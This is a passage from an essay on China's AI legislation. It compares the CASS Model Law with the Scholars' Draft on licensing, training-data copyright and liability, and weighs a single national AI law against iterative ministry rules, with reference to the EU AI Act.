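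The article on labelling duties is more critical, arguing that the duties of different parties overlap, standards of performance vary and the measures provide no remedies. For example, a photographer may lose credibility or work if a platform marks a genuine picture as suspected AI. The article therefore proposes principles for handling wrong labels, along with exceptions for specialist fields and new technology. A right to have a wrong label corrected seems the most urgent of these changes, because platforms have to guess whenever the embedded data is missing.

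### The legislative timetable

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both mentioned plans to submit a draft national AI law to the legislature. The National People's Congress then included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

No draft had appeared by August 2026, and scholars were still asking for one in the autumn. At a conference at Tianjin University on 20 September, its law school dean, Li Shuguang, called for faster work on a "Basic Law on AI". Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, reports that Li's main concern was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Li wants rules on how to identify an agent, what it may do, and how people can record and control its actions.

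Agents were hardly an issue when the ministries wrote the Interim Measures, which deal with services that generate content. A law drafted in 2023 would probably have left agents out too. That is a reason for caution about a single statute, although Li thinks the growth of agents makes it more urgent to pass one.

### The two scholars' drafts

Two groups of scholars have drafted their own AI laws in the absence of an official text, but neither draft has legal force. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published the Model Law in August 2023 and later issued a second version. DigiChina's English translation (2023) covers the first version. The other text, the Scholars' Draft, appeared in March 2024, and its drafters came from several universities and a government-affiliated research institute (CSET translation, 2024).

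Liu is not known to have commented on either text, and Liu's job at the university attached to CASS does not imply support for the Model Law.

The drafts differ most clearly on licensing. The Model Law would create a national AI regulator, which would keep a "negative list" of risky activities. A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, but only a simpler filing for other AI. The Scholars' Draft relies more on graded duties, with the heaviest for "critical AI", meaning advanced or especially important systems.

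A permit lets the regulator stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it, which neither a fine nor a lawsuit can do. But the regulator must know in advance which activities are dangerous, and a long list of activities that need permits could delay small companies more than large ones with legal departments. Graded duties avoid the delay but rely on companies to assess their own systems honestly.

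The Scholars' Draft would allow developers to use copyrighted material as training data without permission or payment if the use has a different purpose or function from the original, does not affect the material's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to state their sources prominently. Liu considers this fair use approach inferior to excluding training from copyright altogether.

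A statute could change current practice most on liability. The courts now require claimants to prove fault, and an ordinary claimant has difficulty showing what a company did or failed to do inside its model. A legislature could presume fault and make the provider prove that it took care, perhaps only for riskier systems. It could also impose liability without fault, but in cases like the chatbot case this would make companies pay for errors they cannot yet prevent.

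### One statute or many small rules

Support for a single law is strong among Chinese legal scholars. The 2024 collection *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* contains short papers by eight experts. Its editors described faster legislation as the mainstream view in the field, but acknowledged serious disagreement about the aims, structure and detailed rules of a law. At least four of the eight experts had helped to write the Scholars' Draft, so the collection is not a neutral sample.

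Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues for a dedicated law with trust as its central purpose. Wang, who also teaches at Liu's law school, thinks that China's scattered rules leave gaps and sometimes regulate the same thing twice. Labelling is some evidence of this duplication, since a provider now has to read the deep synthesis rules, the Interim Measures, the labelling measures and a technical standard.

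Labelling also supports the opposite case. The ministries set a general duty, saw how the technology developed and added detail about two years later. A statute would have been slower to amend, and it is the wrong place for details such as the format of file metadata. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", partly because the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible.

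*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to early, strict and comprehensive regulation for a different reason. It argues that such regulation treats AI as one thing and its risks as if they all arrived at once. The essay traces much of the danger to a mismatch between what a system can do and how well it can judge what it should do. It therefore proposes matching a system's powers to its judgement and to the task. The idea is attractive for AI agents, but a legislature would need a workable test of judgement before it could write the rule.

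Both sides use the European Union's AI Act as a comparison. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets extensive duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly face transparency requirements, and most other AI faces few or no new duties.

Wang cites the criticism that the EU's strict grading makes it harder for small and medium-sized companies to enter the market, but notes complaints that lighter regulation in the United States permits data abuse and discrimination. In *人工智能立法* (2024), Zhang Limei and a different Xu Wei, who works in Chongqing, draw on the EU's experience more favourably. They want a general law with specific rules beneath it, clear safety limits, and controls that regulators can adjust to each setting. They also warn that treating everything as a security matter would hold back industry. Sun Jin and Pazilya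 Yusup (2026), in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. Liu has no known comparison of the EU Act with China's approach.

A general law with detailed rules beneath it looks like the most practical arrangement. The law could settle the copyright status of AI training nationwide and change the basic rules on liability, two questions that have waited for years. Rules on labels and testing methods change faster, so the ministries can keep setting them. Zhou Hui, a researcher at CASS, calls a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI, according to China Daily. Such a framework need not contain every technical rule.

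Other statutes will also continue to govern some problems. In September 2026, People's Daily introduced a discussion of AI and the law with questions about rights in training data, rumours made with AI, and accidents involving driver-assistance systems. Traffic law already deals with accidents, and a general AI law would have to accommodate it.

Liu's own proposals do not favour either side of the debate over a national AI law. The exception to parental consent and the exclusion of training from copyright could each go into an existing statute or a general AI law. Liu's preference for phased evaluations of platforms concerns how to enforce rules in one field, and both supporters and opponents of a national law could share it.
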